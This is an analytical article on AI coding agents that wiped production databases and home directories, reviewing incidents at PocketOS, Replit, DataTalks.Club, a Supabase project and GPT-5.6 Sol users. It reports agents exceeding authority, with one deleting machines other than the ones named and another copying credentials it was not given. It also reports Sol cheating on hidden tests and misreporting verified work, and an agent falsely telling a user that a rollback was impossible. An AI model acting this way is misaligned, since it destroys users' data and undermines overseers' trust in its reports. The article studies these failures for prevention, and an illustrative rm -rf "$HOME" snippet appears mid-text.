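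The two systems differ in more than the curated layer, so their scores can't show how much the layer contributes. Kim also works for DAQUV, the company behind the second system. Both results, though, depended on more than the bare schema, either the data or a prepared account of what it means. An agent fixing a test in a project may have neither. David Loker of the code review company CodeRabbit told Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, that large companies' older code has far less documentation for an AI to use. He also described an assistant's code that looked valid but relied on faulty assumptions about the system and would have taken down the production database.

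Even a score of 94 per cent would be little reassurance in the shop's case, because these benchmarks test whether a model can get information from a database. A model can answer every question about `accounts` correctly without having to judge whether anyone would miss the rows if they were deleted. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) makes the task more realistic, with 104 queries across 17 datasets and four database systems, but it also tests question answering.

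### How agents hold to a first diagnosis

Fixing a failing test also requires diagnosis, and the newest models still make many mistakes at it. Jiang and colleagues gave agents a bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and asked them to point to the lines that caused the failure. GPT-6 Astra did best in their full comparison, averaged over three attempts at each bug. It found 86.1 per cent of the right files but only 72.6 per cent of the faulty blocks of code within them. The researchers read the agents' sessions and found a recurring pattern they call tunnel vision, in which the agent settles early on a plausible local explanation and rarely recovers if its first search missed the real cause.

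A wrong diagnosis may be worse than none. In a pilot on six of the bugs, Jiang and colleagues gave diagnoses of varying quality to an agent that had to make the repair. The agent edited the faulty code in 50 per cent of its attempts with a good diagnosis, 11.1 per cent with no diagnosis, and 0 per cent with a poor one. Six bugs are too few to put much weight on the exact figures.

*SREGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair running systems, includes an example close to the shop's. A program kept crashing because it could not connect to its database. Agents often blamed a shortage of memory because the memory limits were low. But they had also seen that the machine accepted a network connection while the database refused one, which pointed away from memory. In one run, the agent repeatedly mentioned the command that sets the database's password as a possible cause, but still settled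 on memory. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) lists this behaviour among reasoning failures in cloud diagnosis. It classifies an agent as anchored if the agent considers fewer than two reasonable alternatives before committing to a cause.

The evidence against a wrong theory is often already in the session. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced where errors entered failed runs and found that 68 runs, or 72 per cent, contained evidence that contradicted the mistake before its effects appeared. Agents acted on it in only 7 of them. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. When agents did notice trouble, they usually made a new plan based on the same belief, so the problem came back in another form. These figures cover failed runs, so they don't measure how often agents catch a mistake and go on to succeed.

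The mistakes also come early. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents working in a terminal. In half of them, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. Most of these errors were epistemic, meaning that they lay in what the agent took to be true. The typical run was beyond recovery by about step 12 but showed no visible sign of failure until about step 16. The seven models studied, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025, and current models may well fail less often or later. On a database, a run can become unrecoverable much sooner, since one committed `TRUNCATE` is enough.

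More controlled experiments suggest that noticing evidence and revising a belief are separate skills. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models a conclusion that followed from some facts, then added a fact that weakened it. GPT-5-mini recognised that the new fact weakened the conclusion in 95.4 per cent of cases but changed its answer correctly in only 20.3 per cent. GPT-5.1 changed its answer correctly in 3.5 per cent. Extended reasoning suppressed this failure in another model, Qwen3-32B, so these figures may be a poor guide to a coding agent that reasons at length before each command.

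The user can also give the model a wrong theory. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports on agents that were given a wrong hypothesis before they searched for an answer. Depending on the model, they found less of the opposing evidence, opened less of what they found, or opened it and still gave the wrong answer. A developer who writes "the old test data is getting in the way again" could have the same effect on an agent with access to a database.

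Finally, agents tend to stop at one cause. *RoboDx* (2026) had agents diagnose faulty robot software without seeing the code, by choosing which measurements to take. Anthropic's Opus named the cause in 32 of 44 tasks with a single fault, but both causes in only 10 of 50 tasks with two. The prompt didn't mention that there might be two, which may account for some of the drop. The shop also had two faults: a connection string that pointed to production and a test that assumed an empty table. An agent that found the problem with the test could have stopped before it checked the connection string.

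### The Supabase loss: a live database as a disposable one

On 28 July 2026, a developer lost a live Supabase database within about ten minutes of starting a session with Claude Opus 5, according to the developer's own Reddit post. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) lists that post with two later write-ups, and *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) retells the story for a Russian security news site. All of these accounts rest on the developer's report.

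The developer was reworking a personal website and let the agent explore the code, run commands and repair the schema. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` with the live database's address in place of the shadow database's. Prisma wipes the shadow database, so it wiped the live one, then rebuilt the schema from an out-of-date migrations folder. The reset affected all 22 tables, and the site lost its user records, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, disappeared entirely because the old folder didn't include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

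The agent wrongly believed that this address was safe to use as a shadow database. Antipov attributes this to the agent mistaking production for a temporary environment. But the developer had connected the agent directly to the live database, so it may have known which database it had and believed that a command called `diff` would only make a comparison. Checking the host name would have corrected the first mistake, but the agent would have needed Prisma's documentation to correct the second. Drift made the damage worse, but even with an up-to-date folder, Prisma would have rebuilt every table without its data.

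### DataTalks.Club: a list that contained the live system

The course platform DataTalks.Club lost its database on 26 February 2026 without any SQL commands being run. Its developer, Alexey Grigorev, describes the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written under the name alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud servers and databases. Terraform records everything it manages in a state file, which Grigorev had left on his old computer.

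Without the state file, Terraform treated the existing system as missing and began to build a second one. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the old state file and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. Grigorev didn't notice the swap. The agent then proposed running `terraform destroy`, saying that "destroying them through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler".

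Grigorev shared the assistant's false belief that Terraform's list contained only the duplicates. He writes that the proposal looked logical because Terraform had created the duplicates, so he let the command run. It removed the database, the servers and the network around them. The platform held two and a half years of coursework. Amazon's support team restored the database a day later, and one table had 1,943,200 rows.

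The trouble began with the missing state file, but the deletion became possible only when the agent swapped the old file back in. Before that, the same command would have removed only what Terraform had just created. Claude had also advised Grigorev to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He calls the incident his own fault. His account doesn't include what the agent wrote when it replaced the state file, so it is unclear whether the agent understood what the old file contained.

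### The home directory: a safeguard that did not hold

*Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026) describes a session in August 2026 in which the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude Fable to stop other agents from filling his disk with temporary files. Fable began a critical review of its own design, which he hadn't asked for. The review set off Anthropic's safety classifier twice, and each time the software switched to an older model, first Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 correctly saw that a link inside the temporary folder might lead a clean-up script to delete files elsewhere. It wrote a "safe" delete script that was supposed to work only inside the temporary folder. To prove that the script would not delete anything else, Opus 4.8 ran it on Guillemot's home directory, the folder that holds all of a user's own files, and the script deleted the directory.

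By this account, the agent wrongly believed that the safeguard worked, and tested it in a way that would be disastrous if it didn't. It could have tested the script just as well on a throwaway folder outside the temporary one. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* puts the loss at 700 GB, including a week's work, and blames a "variable collision", which normally means that a script used one name for two different things. In that case the false belief would be about which folder the name referred to. Both versions come from Guillemot's report of what happened on his own machine. He recovered many of the files from online copies and fragments on the disk.

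OpenAI has found a mistake of the second kind in its own coding agent. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux on an investigation into a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, the model had tried to redefine `$HOME`, which normally refers to the home directory, as a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home directory, which Sottiaux calls an "honest mistake". This happened mostly when users had given the agent full access and switched off its protections.

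A folder can mislead an agent just as a name can. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who had an AI agent work on copies of his files to protect the originals. One of the copies contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk, in this case the live files. The agent wrongly believed that everything inside the copy was disposable. When it cleared out the copy, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The report comes from a single Reddit post, which has since been deleted. Other Reddit users blamed the developer for keeping no remote backup.

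## Why the model acts on its theory without checking or asking

A wrong theory of the schema does no harm until the agent acts on it. In the shop example, the agent could have run one query for creation dates, which would have cast serious doubt on its theory before anything was lost, or asked the developer whether `accounts` held real customers, but it did neither. Whether that was a poor decision depends on how much time and effort a check takes, how likely the agent is to be wrong and how much a mistake would destroy.

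### When a check is worth making

Suppose a check is decisive, meaning that it always reveals whether the agent's theory is right. Let p be the chance that the theory is wrong, L the loss if the agent then deletes the data, and c the cost of the check, in the same unit as L. An agent that never checks loses p × L on average. An agent that always checks pays c each time and keeps the data. Checking is therefore the cheaper policy when

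```
p × L > c,   that is, when   p > c / L
```

Suppose the query takes one minute and rebuilding the shop's records would take 200 working hours (12,000 minutes), or five weeks for one person. The agent should then check whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 in 12,000, so it should skip the query only if it is more than 99.99 per cent sure. If it is 90 per cent sure, as in the earlier calculation, skipping the query saves one minute but carries an expected loss of 20 hours, a tenth of the rebuilding time.

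Few checks catch every mistake, so the agent has to divide the threshold by the fraction of mistakes the check catches. The figures below are invented, except for the 90 per cent, which comes from the earlier example of the creation dates.

| What the agent does first | Cost | Chance of revealing a mistake | Worth doing if the chance of being wrong exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a decisive query | 1 minute | 100% | 1 in 12,000 |
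| Counts accounts by creation date | 1 minute | 90% | 1 in 10,800 |
| Asks the developer | 15 minutes | 50% | 1 in 400 |

Asking is more disruptive than running a query because it breaks the developer's concentration, and it reveals less because the developer may share the agent's mistake, as Grigorev did at DataTalks.Club. Even so, an agent with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong should ask if it has no better check. If a recent backup cut the loss to four hours, the decisive query would still be worth running whenever the chance of being wrong exceeded 1 in 240, and 10 per cent is far above that.

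The rule's weak point is that the agent has to estimate p, the chance of error, itself. If it sets p to zero, no loss is large enough to justify a query. Common explanations for why agents skip the check are that their training doesn't penalize data loss, that they are overconfident, that they treat whatever the user hasn't forbidden as allowed, or that they avoid interrupting the user.

### Training that rewards the passing test

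During reinforcement learning, a score stands in for the user's satisfaction. If the score depends only on whether the tests pass, losing data doesn't lower it. L in the rule is then zero, so no check is worth making, and even a slight penalty for extra steps would favour a model that deletes without checking.

OpenAI trained GPT‑5‑Codex to rerun tests until they passed, although its short description of that training doesn't give the full scoring rule. Training for later models takes some account of lost data. OpenAI lists avoiding data-destructive actions among the safety training it gave GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI deployed earlier models with extra prompts urging caution, but trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data without such prompts, while also making the model more autonomous.

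OpenAI's test for this habit measures whether a model can finish a task without overwriting changes and data that testers planted in its working environment. A model could learn to protect a colleague's half-finished file and still misjudge a table on a remote server. Nobody has published a test of whether GPT-5.6's caution carries over from local files to remote databases.

There is better evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, tries hard to get high scores. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source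 code that gave the expected answer.

This evidence is only suggestive. Cheating differs from making an honest mistake, and a model may cheat to raise its score without being careless about data. METR also notes that the prompts in its own software can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's communications and legal teams reviewed and approved METR's post before publication.

A causal test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, penalize only one for losing data, and compare how often each checks before deleting. The closest experiments are about asking questions. *CLEAT* (2026) presents a training method for general-purpose agents and tests it on both complete and vague instructions. The trained agent asked a question before answering 85.6 per cent of the vague instructions, a higher rate than any other method in the comparison. It correctly decided whether to ask in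 83.95 per cent of all cases.

So training can change how readily an agent asks. This makes it plausible that ordinary training on coding tasks has made agents ask less, though *CLEAT* doesn't show that it has. The trained agent still misjudged about one instruction in six, so it was far less reliable than a 1 in 12,000 threshold would require.

### Overconfidence

An agent could have learned to value data properly and still skip the check because it is too confident in its theory. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 90 per cent of the time when its stated confidence is 90 per cent. If the shop's agent is right only 70 per cent of the time when it is 99.99 per cent confident that a table is disposable, it will follow the rule and still delete real customer records.

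OpenAI's review of simulated coding sessions with GPT-5.6 provides some indirect evidence, listing overstated confidence and overclaimed success as typical of the low-severity faults it found. But what a model reports to its user may differ from what it has concluded. In one session at OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to state that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was untrue, according to a summary by OpenAI's automated monitor. When the user challenged it, the model found that the script had simply assigned the expected answer. Even a perfectly calibrated model could misreport its work in this way.

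The studies of diagnosis in the previous section are closer to the shop's case. In most of the failed runs that contained contrary evidence, agents either never mentioned it or acknowledged it and carried on. These agents seem overconfident, but they could also have carried on with low confidence because they had no better idea. The studies recorded what the agents did with the evidence, not how sure they were.

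To measure calibration directly, an experimenter could stop an agent before each destructive command, ask it for the probability that anyone needs the data, and compare its answers with the facts. A few hundred trials would reveal gross overconfidence, but they could hardly show that an agent is safe to delete without checking. If an agent makes no mistakes in n independent trials, the experimenter can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 12,000 would take about 36,000 deletions in a row without an error, and the result would hold only for databases like those in the trials. Running the query before each deletion takes much less work than proving that the agent can do without it.

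### A request taken as permission

OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6's misbehaviour in coding to eagerness to finish the task and an overly permissive reading of instructions, in which the model assumes that an action is allowed unless the user has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it.

OpenAI illustrates this with a case from its own staff. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (simulated computers running on shared hardware), which OpenAI's published summary calls 1, 2 and 3. The model didn't find those names in the one namespace (a named group of cloud resources) it searched, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed their worktrees (working copies of a project's code). The model later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 (changes not yet saved to the project's history)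 may have been lost. It stopped after the user objected.

The failed search was strong evidence that the model had misunderstood something. It could easily have looked in another namespace, or asked the user, who was evidently following closely enough to object. The summary leaves open what the model believed about machines 5, 6 and 7. It may have mistaken them for the machines the user meant, under different names, or it may have known they were different and assumed the user wouldn't mind.

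In a second, clearer case from the same set, a job that tracked objects could not read its files in the cloud, and the user had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep the work running. The model searched hidden folders for stored credentials, copied an access-token file and two other files to the remote machine, and restarted the job. The user had not authorised it to find credentials and move them between machines. An agent that did the same could get from a harmless test database to a live one without being given the password.

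OpenAI bases its diagnosis on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it acts. This is better evidence than a log of commands because it can include the model's justification for an action. The diagnosis is still an interpretation of what the model wrote, and OpenAI hasn't published the reasoning from these cases.

OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue real coding sessions by OpenAI staff from the same point, with another model simulating the results of their commands. GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, though OpenAI describes the absolute rate as low. Because both models started from identical sessions, this is fairly good evidence that switching from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol increases such actions. It doesn't isolate permissive reading as the reason, since the models differ in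 many ways.

OpenAI suspects that part of the increase comes from greater persistence, especially when the model reasons at the highest effort settings. It has seen stronger effects when the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, stresses persistence. A simple experiment that changed only the lines about persistence would provide causal evidence, but the system card includes no figures from one.

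Permissive reading also doesn't explain some losses. In the Windows junctions case, TechRadar reports that the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The agent broke this explicit instruction because it mistook links to the live files for ordinary folders. Similarly, a developer in the shop could have written "never delete customer data", and the agent could have agreed and still emptied `accounts` because it believed the customers were in `users`.

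### The cost of interrupting

An agent that asked about every step would be useless, so its developers have good reason to limit its questions. Unnecessary questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, and irrelevant answers take up room in the material the agent works from. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 700 software tasks with missing information, in which an agent could question a simulated user before starting work. The study looked for the kinds of missing information most closely associated with failure, so that agents could focus their questions on those.

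Coding products follow the same reasoning. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that the default settings let Codex, its coding agent, edit source code in the project folder without asking permission for every change. In the usual automatic mode, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex must ask before it edits files outside that folder or runs a command that needs the network. Connecting to a production database on another machine would normally need the network, so the software asks the user even if the model sees no reason to. If the user switches to full access, only the model's own judgement determines whether it asks. A session without questions therefore doesn't prove that the model decided against asking, because the user may have turned the questions off.

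OpenAI may also regard needless questions as a fault in the model. One of its evaluations treats a request for confirmation as "task avoidance" if the task is already clear and no policy requires one. But OpenAI uses that evaluation to test whether a monitor can detect the behaviour from the model's reasoning, so it doesn't prove that training penalised questions.

Models do ask when they have a clear rule. When GPT-5.6 operates a computer through its screen, OpenAI's policy requires it to get confirmation before certain high-risk steps, and the three models in the family scored at least 0.98 on doing so for financial transactions. This suggests that whether a model asks depends largely on whether it recognises that it should. That is harder to recognise when emptying a table than when spending money, because emptying a table is routine in some databases and disastrous in others.

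Experiments suggest that coding agents are poor at deciding what to ask when left to themselves. *CONTRA* (2026) compared several methods for making this decision, using agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with a budget of five questions. Methods that leave the decision to the model often missed necessary questions. *CONTRA*'s own method instead has the agent write a program for each possible answer to a question, then runs the programs and keeps the question only if they behave differently. Of the methods compared, this one best balanced asking necessary questions with avoiding unnecessary ones. With the same underlying model, it also found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code and OpenHands, two widely used coding agents.

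As with checking, asking a question is worthwhile only if the answer could change what the agent does. In the shop, learning that the rows belonged to real customers would have led to a different repair, such as pointing the test at another database. But the agent would first have to think of the question, and it would have to consider more than the test results, because the test passes whether or not the rows belong to customers.

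In two other experiments, the agent is instructed to ask, so the results show how well it asks, not whether it would have asked unprompted. *ClarEval* (2026) makes clear programming problems ambiguous, for instance by removing the specific logic of the task, and instructs the agent to ask about anything unclear. *SWE-Clar* (2026) has an agent interview a simulated client before building software. The client answers from a complete list of requirements, and a supervising model checks each answer before the agent receives it. Separate scores measure whether the software passes its acceptance tests and whether the agent can answer questions about what the client wanted. The shop's agent would have done well on the first score and badly on the second.

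All of these experiments deal with gaps in the request, but the shop's developer left no obvious gap. *Curiosity by Design* (2025), for example, trained one small model to recognise vague programming requests and another to write questions about them. "Make this failing test pass" states the task and the measure of success, so a system that examines only the wording would probably not flag it as vague. The agent didn't know that it was missing a fact about the database.

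Reluctance to interrupt the developer gives an agent a reason not to ask questions, but it doesn't explain why the agent would skip a check that interrupts nobody, such as a query for creation dates. An agent that was only reluctant to bother its user would run more checks of its own to compensate, but the shop's agent ran none.

### The GPT-5.6 Sol losses of July 2026

All four explanations came up in some form after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. Four days later, Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, wrote that the model had deleted his Mac's home directory on 10 July, and almost all his files with it. On the same day, the developer Bruno Lemos posted that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted his whole production database, and said no other model had ever done this to him. The Indian Express's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* collected these posts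 and one from a third developer, Joey Kudish, who lost some files but had backups. The newspaper cautioned that such reports are not statistically reliable evidence against the model.

In OpenAI's 16 July response, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, attributed the lost home directories to an "honest mistake" with `$HOME`. Willison quotes him as saying that the affected users had most commonly been running Codex with full access and without either its sandbox, which limits what commands can reach, or auto review, an automatic check on risky actions.

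Sottiaux's statement doesn't include the commands, but an invented example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose an agent wants to test a program without touching the user's settings. It gives the program a temporary home directory and removes it afterwards:

```sh
export HOME=/tmp/test-home
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

If both lines run in one shell, the second deletes the temporary folder. If the agent sends them as two separate commands, each may start a new shell. `$HOME` would then have its normal value, and the second line would delete everything in the user's home folder. In the shop, a `BEGIN` sent separately would likewise have had no effect on the commands that followed. Printing `$HOME` immediately before deleting it, in the same shell, would take less than a second and show which folder was about to be deleted.

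Models from more than one company have made this type of error. Tom's Hardware reports that in Guillemot's case, Claude Opus 4.8 correctly identified the home directory as dangerous to delete before the test's clean-up step deleted it. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user of a Codex model older than GPT-5.6 describes asking it to delete unnecessary files in a project folder and losing about 700 GB from the computer's main drive.

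The deletion of a home directory does not always depend on what the model assumes about `$HOME`. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Windows user who lost the whole home directory after asking Codex on 4 August to audit the files of earlier sessions. One session file included a copy of Codex's own safety instructions, which contained an example of a destructive command. The Bash shell interpreted text in that file as code and ran the command.

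The explanation fits Lemos's loss poorly. Deleting a home directory removes a database only if the database keeps its files there, as a small SQLite project might. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Sol had decided without prompting to run "destructive integration tests". An integration test checks that several parts of a program work together, often including a database. If the settings contained a connection string for the production database, running the tests could have caused the loss.

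If that account is right, the agent may have believed it was connected to a test database, which would make this the same kind of mistake as in the shop. Or it may have known the database was live and considered the tests part of its job, which would fit OpenAI's description of permissive reading. The word "destructive" suggests that somebody knew the tests would delete data, but it doesn't show which database the agent thought they would reach. The public accounts, which come from Lemos's own report, don't settle this.

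Permissions may still have been a common factor in the two losses. Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare* ("OpenAI confirms that GPT-5.6 deleted files without authorisation"), a Romanian report based on The Register, describes how Lemos defended the model in an internal discussion after the first loss, blaming the user's settings, and then admitted that the same thing had happened to him. Full access would explain why nothing stopped either deletion, but not why the model attempted them.

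Sottiaux accepted that Codex should not behave this way even with full access. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* reports that he promised to update the instructions Codex gives the model, steer more users towards safer permission settings and add safeguards to the software around the model. He called such incidents extremely rare and said a detailed post-mortem would follow in the coming days.

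Reports of OpenAI's fixes appeared about a month later. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, an automated digest, says OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, strengthened its automatic checks on high-risk deletion commands and added reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relays a report by The Decoder, adds that deletion commands now verify their target before they run. OpenAI also removed a way for users to turn on full access by accident, so some who lost files may not have meant to accept the risk. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither mentions Lemos's database or makes clear whether it is describing the promised post-mortem.

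The added training shows that OpenAI considers the model's habits part of the problem. But even if deletions became rarer after August, it would be unclear whether the training was the cause, because the instructions and automatic checks also changed. Complaints have continued with a later model. A gpt-6-sol user claims more than $10,000 in costs in lasertiger's *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a report on Codex's public issue tracker. Nobody has independently confirmed the figure.

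The August fixes closely match the explanation for the home directories. A check on the target of a deletion command should catch an `rm` aimed at a user's home directory, but it would probably miss a test suite that empties tables over an ordinary database connection, because Codex itself runs only the command that starts the tests.

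## How permissions and backups decide the size of the loss

Suppose the shop's agent sends `TRUNCATE accounts CASCADE` again, with the same mistaken theory. If it is connected to the test database, the command deletes some fixtures and does no harm. If it is connected to production with a read-only login, PostgreSQL refuses the command. If the production login has full rights, the command empties all three tables, and the shop's loss depends on how recent a copy it can restore.

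| What the agent's login allows | Newest usable copy | What the shop loses for good |
|---|---|---|
| Anything, on the test database only | Not needed | Nothing |
| Reading production | Not needed | Nothing |
| Anything, on production | One hour old | Up to an hour of changes |
| Anything, on production | Three months old | About 1,000 customers, and three months of orders and invoices |
| Anything, on production | None | All its customers, orders and invoices |

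The figure of 1,000 customers comes from the earlier example, in which the shop gained about eleven accounts a day. The first column concerns least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. Teams can break this rule without knowing it, because a key made for one small job may give access to much more.

### PocketOS: a token for web addresses

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The fullest account of how it lost its database is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder, Jer Crane. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April 2026.

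The agent was the code editor Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch, which normally means that a password or key is not the one a service requires. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of disk storage. PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, keeps a customer's database on a volume.

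To do that, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for Railway's programming interface. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains from the command line. He didn't know that it also let the holder delete production volumes.

The agent then sent a single request, whose working part was this:

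```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The request identifies the volume by a string of letters and digits and doesn't mention an environment, so a person reading it could not have told whether it would delete a staging volume or the production one. Railway's interface deleted the production volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

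The backups disappeared too, because Railway stores a volume's backups on the volume itself. Railway's documentation page *Backups* lists as a caveat that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, his customers, the rental firms, had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up within those three months no longer had accounts, though the payment company was still billing them.

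Crane blames Railway for issuing tokens that all have unlimited power. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies for Railway that the company already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but Crane's token covered his whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

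Each of them is partly right. A token limited to staging should have failed when used on a production volume. But the three narrower kinds of token Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, not which operations it can perform. The only finer permissions he mentions are in a separate system for outside apps. A token for one project could apparently still delete that project's volumes, even if its owner wanted it only for managing web domains.

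Railway's programming interface was also dangerous for people. Eleven days earlier, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, asked for help on Railway's support forum after making the same request. Two volumes were attached at the same location and the database wouldn't start, so antjanlaban deleted one, but chose the one with the production data. The post doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that customers have 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the website, but that a deletion through the programming interface is immediate and permanent.

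### How much PocketOS recovered

Crane's account overstates the final loss because he published it while he was still relying on the three-month-old copy. On Sunday 26 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, includes confirmation from both companies. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again "with all their data".

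News reports are slightly more cautious. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full", and PC Gamer's *Here we go again* identifies the source as a more recent backup. A backup can't contain anything written after it was made, and none of these accounts gives the age of this one. PocketOS therefore probably recovered nearly everything, with a possible gap just before the deletion. The three months of reservations were missing for about two days.

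The data came from what Railway calls disaster backups, which it keeps at another site in case a data centre fails. Abdelwahab explains that the agent's request had also deleted Railway's records of the backups, so the backups looked unavailable on the website. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. But Crane had posted publicly to Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, and he spent most of the outage waiting for an answer. More than 30 hours later, he still didn't know whether recovery was possible.

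Crane couldn't have counted on this rescue either, because a company that relies on a backup it can't see or restore itself depends on its host's goodwill. When antjanlaban asked whether Railway had any backup of its own, the employee's reply didn't mention disaster backups. The thread records no recovery, and the forum software later marked it as solved because of inactivity.

### Replit: a freeze that existed only in writing

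Nine months before the PocketOS case, an agent on Replit, a service for building apps by describing them in conversation, deleted a database despite an explicit order to change nothing. The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin called the program a demo app, although its data was real.

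In July 2025, after nine days of work on the app, Lemkin declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program or its data. He had no setting to enforce it, so he gave the agent written instructions, including eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent could still make changes. It also had direct access to live data because Replit used one database for development and production at the time, which Lemkin hadn't realised.

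During the freeze, the agent's queries came back empty, and it ran commands that deleted the live data. SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked", a description that Fortune (2025) traces to the agent's own answers under questioning. The agent may instead have taken the empty results to mean that the tables held nothing worth keeping. That would be a misunderstanding of the schema, like the one in the shop example, but the published accounts don't include enough of the session to show which explanation is right.

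When Lemkin then asked about getting the data back, the agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, would not work. He tried the rollback anyway, and it restored the data. SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed the restoration and attributed the agent's claim to hallucination, in which a model produces false statements that sound plausible. According to SaaStr, the agent made the error because it couldn't read Replit's internal documentation on backups. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up on recoverable data.

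Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced changes within days. The most important was to separate development and production databases automatically. He also promised better rollback, agent access to the internal documentation, and a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that a planning mode is a real freeze, since it restrains the agent only while the mode is on.

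According to its current documentation, Replit gives each published app its own production database. On current infrastructure, this happens automatically if the development database contains data. For an older type of development database, the developer has to turn on the option when publishing. An agent that empties a separate development database can no longer delete the customers' records along with it, even if it is wrong about what the tables contain.

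### Written and enforced prohibitions

Lemkin's freeze was a written prohibition that the model read along with everything else in the session, and it worked only if the model followed it. Replit's separation of databases blocks the agent from reaching production data from its development session, even if it tries.

PocketOS also had written safety instructions, some in Crane's project settings and some supplied by Cursor. Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing" and argues that the limits belong in the token system and in the interface that receives deletion requests.

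A written rule is particularly weak against an honest mistake. The shop's agent could have agreed never to delete customer data and still emptied `accounts`, because the false belief that caused the deletion would also make the rule seem irrelevant. Putting the rule in capital letters doesn't help, because the agent would still think it didn't apply.

Enforcement can fail when someone chooses the wrong setting. Railway offered narrower tokens, but they didn't protect users who had created a broad one. The software can also contain bugs. Crane writes that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which was supposed to keep the agent from making changes. An agent had deleted files and terminated programs that were running after the user told it not to run anything.

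Written instructions are still useful for rules that no permission setting can express. A database can block all deletions by a login, but it can't block only the ones a shop would regret. A line in the project's instructions such as "`accounts` holds real customers in production" is easy to add and supplies the fact that the shop's agent lacked.

### What an agent's confession is worth

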